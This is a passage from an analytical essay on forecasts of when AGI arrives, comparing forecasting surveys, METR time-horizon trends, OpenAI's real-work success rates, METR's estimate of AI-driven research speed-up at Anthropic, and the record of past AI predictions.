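| Metaculus, "first general AI system" (July 2026) | One system passes a harder list, which includes assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (April–May 2026) | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
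| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | A company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones | Probably 2027 |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. About 1,800 people answered the first question and 1,900 the second. The four-year gap between the answers is probably due much more to the harder list of tests than to disagreement about the speed of progress.

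Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The years in the table assume that this happens. Someone who holds both median views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so it would be wrong to report that experts expect AGI in 2050.

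The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call their milestone a Superhuman AI Researcher, which a system could reach while still being poor at other work, such as law. But they also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That standard is at least as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, yet their date is about two decades earlier. Different definitions can't explain this gap, so the two groups must disagree about the facts.

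Part of this disagreement may come from timing. The institute surveyed its panel half a year before the evidence that persuaded Lifland and colleagues came out. Asking the panel the same question again could show how much of the disagreement is due to timing.

People can also disagree about the same milestone at the same time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, although he read the same evidence as the AI Futures Project and interpreted it in much the same way.

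### How long a horizon is long enough?

To turn a time horizon into a date for AGI, a forecaster has to choose the horizon at which the milestone arrives. The AI Futures Project used to choose such a horizon for its Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his four-month doubling time, this change alone brings the forecast forward by log₂3 × 4, or about six months. The revision may have been sensible, but he had no measurement to establish that one year was the right number.

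By August the group had concluded that this was a serious weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up engineers' work.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, because they come with complete instructions and a program can usually check the result. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that people have still used the chart to argue that AGI is close. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer. Horizons grew in a similar way but differed greatly in length, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for an important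 kind of work is 100 times shorter than coding's, it is 6.6 doublings behind, or more than two years at a four-month doubling time.

The new METR tasks include some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of the results. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

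The most detailed figures on real work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed its own research tasks without help:

| Human time the task needs | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

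In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue against extrapolating from benchmarks. He calculates that 80% horizons derived from benchmarks are 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times longer than those in Google's.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, real work would trail the benchmarks by about 20 months, and a forecaster could add that lag to the date. Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts.

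OpenAI's figures support him only at the 50% reliability level. Fitting METR's curve to the two figures for each month gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the estimates suggest that OpenAI's agents became much more likely to complete a long task without becoming much more dependable on short ones. On METR's own tasks, the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. A theory of why models fail might explain the difference.

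### Will the trend continue?

METR fitted several kinds of curve to the horizons of models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. But the data can't rule out an S-shaped curve that later levels off. If such a curve levelled off at 1,000 hours, growth at 16 hours would still be 98% as fast as on an exponential, and the slowdown would be easy to see only after most of the growth had happened.

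A forecaster therefore needs a reason to expect the trend to speed up or slow down. *METR Time Horizons* suggests a reason to expect a slowdown. Developers recently increased reinforcement learning very quickly because it used only a small share of their computation. If it used 1%, they could multiply it by 30 and still use less than a third of the total. Another thirtyfold increase would then require far more total computation.

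The main reason to expect faster growth is that AI now helps to build AI. METR spent 11 weeks examining this inside Anthropic and published a report on 5 November. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and included unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in computation was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

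Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

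METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

They responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. The dates moved later when they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2 in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

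This method discards most of the model's predictions but keeps its assumptions. Suppose you were 90% confident in the model, and an alternative gave the observed speed-up a 40% chance, ten times the chance the model gave it. Your confidence in the model should then fall to about 47%. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model but reached no firm conclusion. Until they reach one, the February 2027 date deserves less weight than its precision suggests.

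Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised, having expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks the companies' public statements should already have led forecasters to expect more.

### The record so far

Forecasters have a long history of predicting AGI too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1985 machines still could not do most of that work. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, as predicting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky disputed the quotation, but the prediction failed.

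Sceptics have made bad predictions too. In a January 2022 interview, Yann LeCun gave the example of an object that moves when someone pushes the table it is on. He believed that no text in the world explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text was "never gonna learn about this". Within about a year, GPT-3.5 could answer what would happen to the object.

LeCun's claim depended on the auxiliary assumption that text doesn't contain this information. The correct answer counts against that assumption, at least for this example, since either some text describes such scenes or a model can work out the answer from other text. It doesn't show that a model trained on text could learn to push a real table around a room.

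Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% by the middle of 2022, but Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that the median expert on its panel still seemed to be substantially underestimating benchmark progress.

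Cotra, who now works at METR, had a similar experience. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she wrote that this already looked much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. But the confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement was too imprecise to rule out her original forecast.

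Grading every prediction in a document is fairer than picking famous failures that suit one side. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this estimate to about 75%. The same group therefore overestimated the pace of progress in 2025 and, if METR is right about Anthropic, underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026.

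These errors have different implications because Simon and Minsky were predicting a distant endpoint, while Steinhardt's forecasters were predicting the result of one test a year ahead. Benchmark scores can rise faster than expected while AGI remains further off than enthusiasts think, particularly if the benchmarks leave out something that AGI requires.

The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, is still open. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he does. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. Three of the tasks are writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, and making a Nobel-caliber discovery. Brundage can miss only two tasks, so AI has to do at least one of those three. Marcus is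 therefore likely to win even if AI can do most office work, so a win for him would not show that AGI is far away.

### When a pattern is enough

Babylonian astronomers used a cycle of 223 lunar months, a little over 18 years, to predict when lunar eclipses were possible, without knowing why eclipses recurred. The cycle worked because the orbits of the Earth and moon change very little over a few centuries. A forecaster who extends METR's trend without a theory of cognition can reasonably say that waiting for one would mean ignoring the best evidence we have.

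The speed of computer processors also followed a regular trend for years. Around 2000, Intel expected its Pentium 4 design to eventually reach 10 gigahertz. It never got past 3.8 gigahertz, because faster chips leaked too much current and became too hot. The earlier speeds showed no sign of this limit, but engineers who understood the physics of small transistors were better able to predict it.

Time horizons grew faster after the shift towards reinforcement learning, which is some evidence that the trend doesn't depend on one method. But the trend might not continue if computation runs short or if governments or companies decide to slow down. Lifland and colleagues' forecast explicitly assumes that there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown.

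The rival trends predict different time horizons for May 2027. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, a four-month doubling time gives 128 hours, while METR's long-run doubling time of 196.5 days gives 58 hours. These predictions differ by a factor of 2.2, but the confidence interval for Mythos Preview spanned a factor of 6.5, so a measurement that imprecise would probably fit both. METR's new tasks must produce a much narrower interval for a single result to count strongly against either trend.
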